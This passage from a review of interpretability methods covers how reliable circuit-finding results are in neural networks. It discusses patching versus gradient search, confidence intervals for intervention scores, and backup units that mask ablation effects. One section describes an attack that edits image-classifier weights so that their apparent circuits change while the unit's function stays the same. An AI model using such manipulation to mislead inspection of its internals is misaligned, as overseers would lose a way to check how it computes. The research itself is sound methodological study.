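Results also changed with the method. The small remaining advantage in a circuit's own condition was statistically significant when the researchers used activations from corrupted inputs, but not when they used averages. In models above 160 million parameters, circuits found by a gradient-based search recovered 2% to 15% of the original accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for circuits of the same size found by the patching search. Keeping every outgoing connection from the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

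The researchers recommend repeating the search and keeping the connections that most runs select, which raised accuracy by about five points. They also recommend testing each circuit on every type of input. A published circuit from a single run should therefore be treated as one of several that could explain the behaviour.

### Altered circuits and statistical guarantees

Someone who can edit a network's weights can deliberately change its apparent circuits. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky, 2026) presents an attack that does this in image classifiers while preserving the function of the circuit's head, the unit the circuit is meant to explain. The correlation between attribution scores fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. The researchers validated their attacks on networks including AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-201.

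The attack may have made the scores misleading, or the altered network may compute the same function by a different route, in which case a changed circuit would be correct. Ablating both circuits in the altered network would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, a unit's apparent circuit may change while its behavior stays the same.

Intervention results can also mislead by chance. Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop when the results look convincing, which invalidates ordinary confidence intervals. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) defines each score as an average over a stated set of inputs and interventions, then computes confidence intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks.

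In the GPT-2 name circuit, Asiaee copied the activations of selected heads from normal prompts into corrupted ones. Copying three heads recovered 96.4% of the normal behaviour on average. After 110 tests, Asiaee was 95% confident that the true average was at least 90%.

Yet Gong and colleagues found that ablating what appear to be the same three heads reduced the model's preference for the right name by only about 11%. Both results can be correct. Restoring the three heads is nearly enough to recover the behaviour, but the model has backups that mostly compensate when those heads are ablated. A statistical guarantee for one of these tests therefore does not apply to the other.

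The result of an intervention also depends on its strength. In a small classifier of handwritten digits, Asiaee replaced half of the 512 units in a hidden layer with approximations based on the rest. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value on another image, the compressed network agreed with the original 98.4% of the time. At a 50% chance, agreement fell to 55.9%.

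In a separate test at 50%, Asiaee scored one network at 0.674 by counting matching answers and at 0.578 by comparing answer probabilities, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Asiaee acknowledges that the method cannot show whether a score captures the right causal structure. The method also caps recovery at 100% in each test, so it would hide an excess like the one Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

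### What correlation shares and avoids

Correlation also depends on the inputs, as shown by the reversal Kadir and colleagues found on new data. Researchers therefore need to repeat measurements on different inputs for correlations as much as for circuits found by patching.

Recording a network's activity on real inputs introduces no unnatural activity and cannot trigger self-repair or activate a dormant pathway. But recordings cannot distinguish h₁ from h₃ in Makelov and colleagues' small network, because both always equal the output. Changing each one separately shows that only h₃ affects the output.

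Researchers can expose the errors of one intervention with further interventions, such as trying another replacement value or patching the complete state. Further interventions can also reveal backup units, which take over when other units are removed. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can match an irrelevant unit in its activation, its gradient and the effect of ablating it alone. Researchers can distinguish the two only by first removing the units that the backup would replace.
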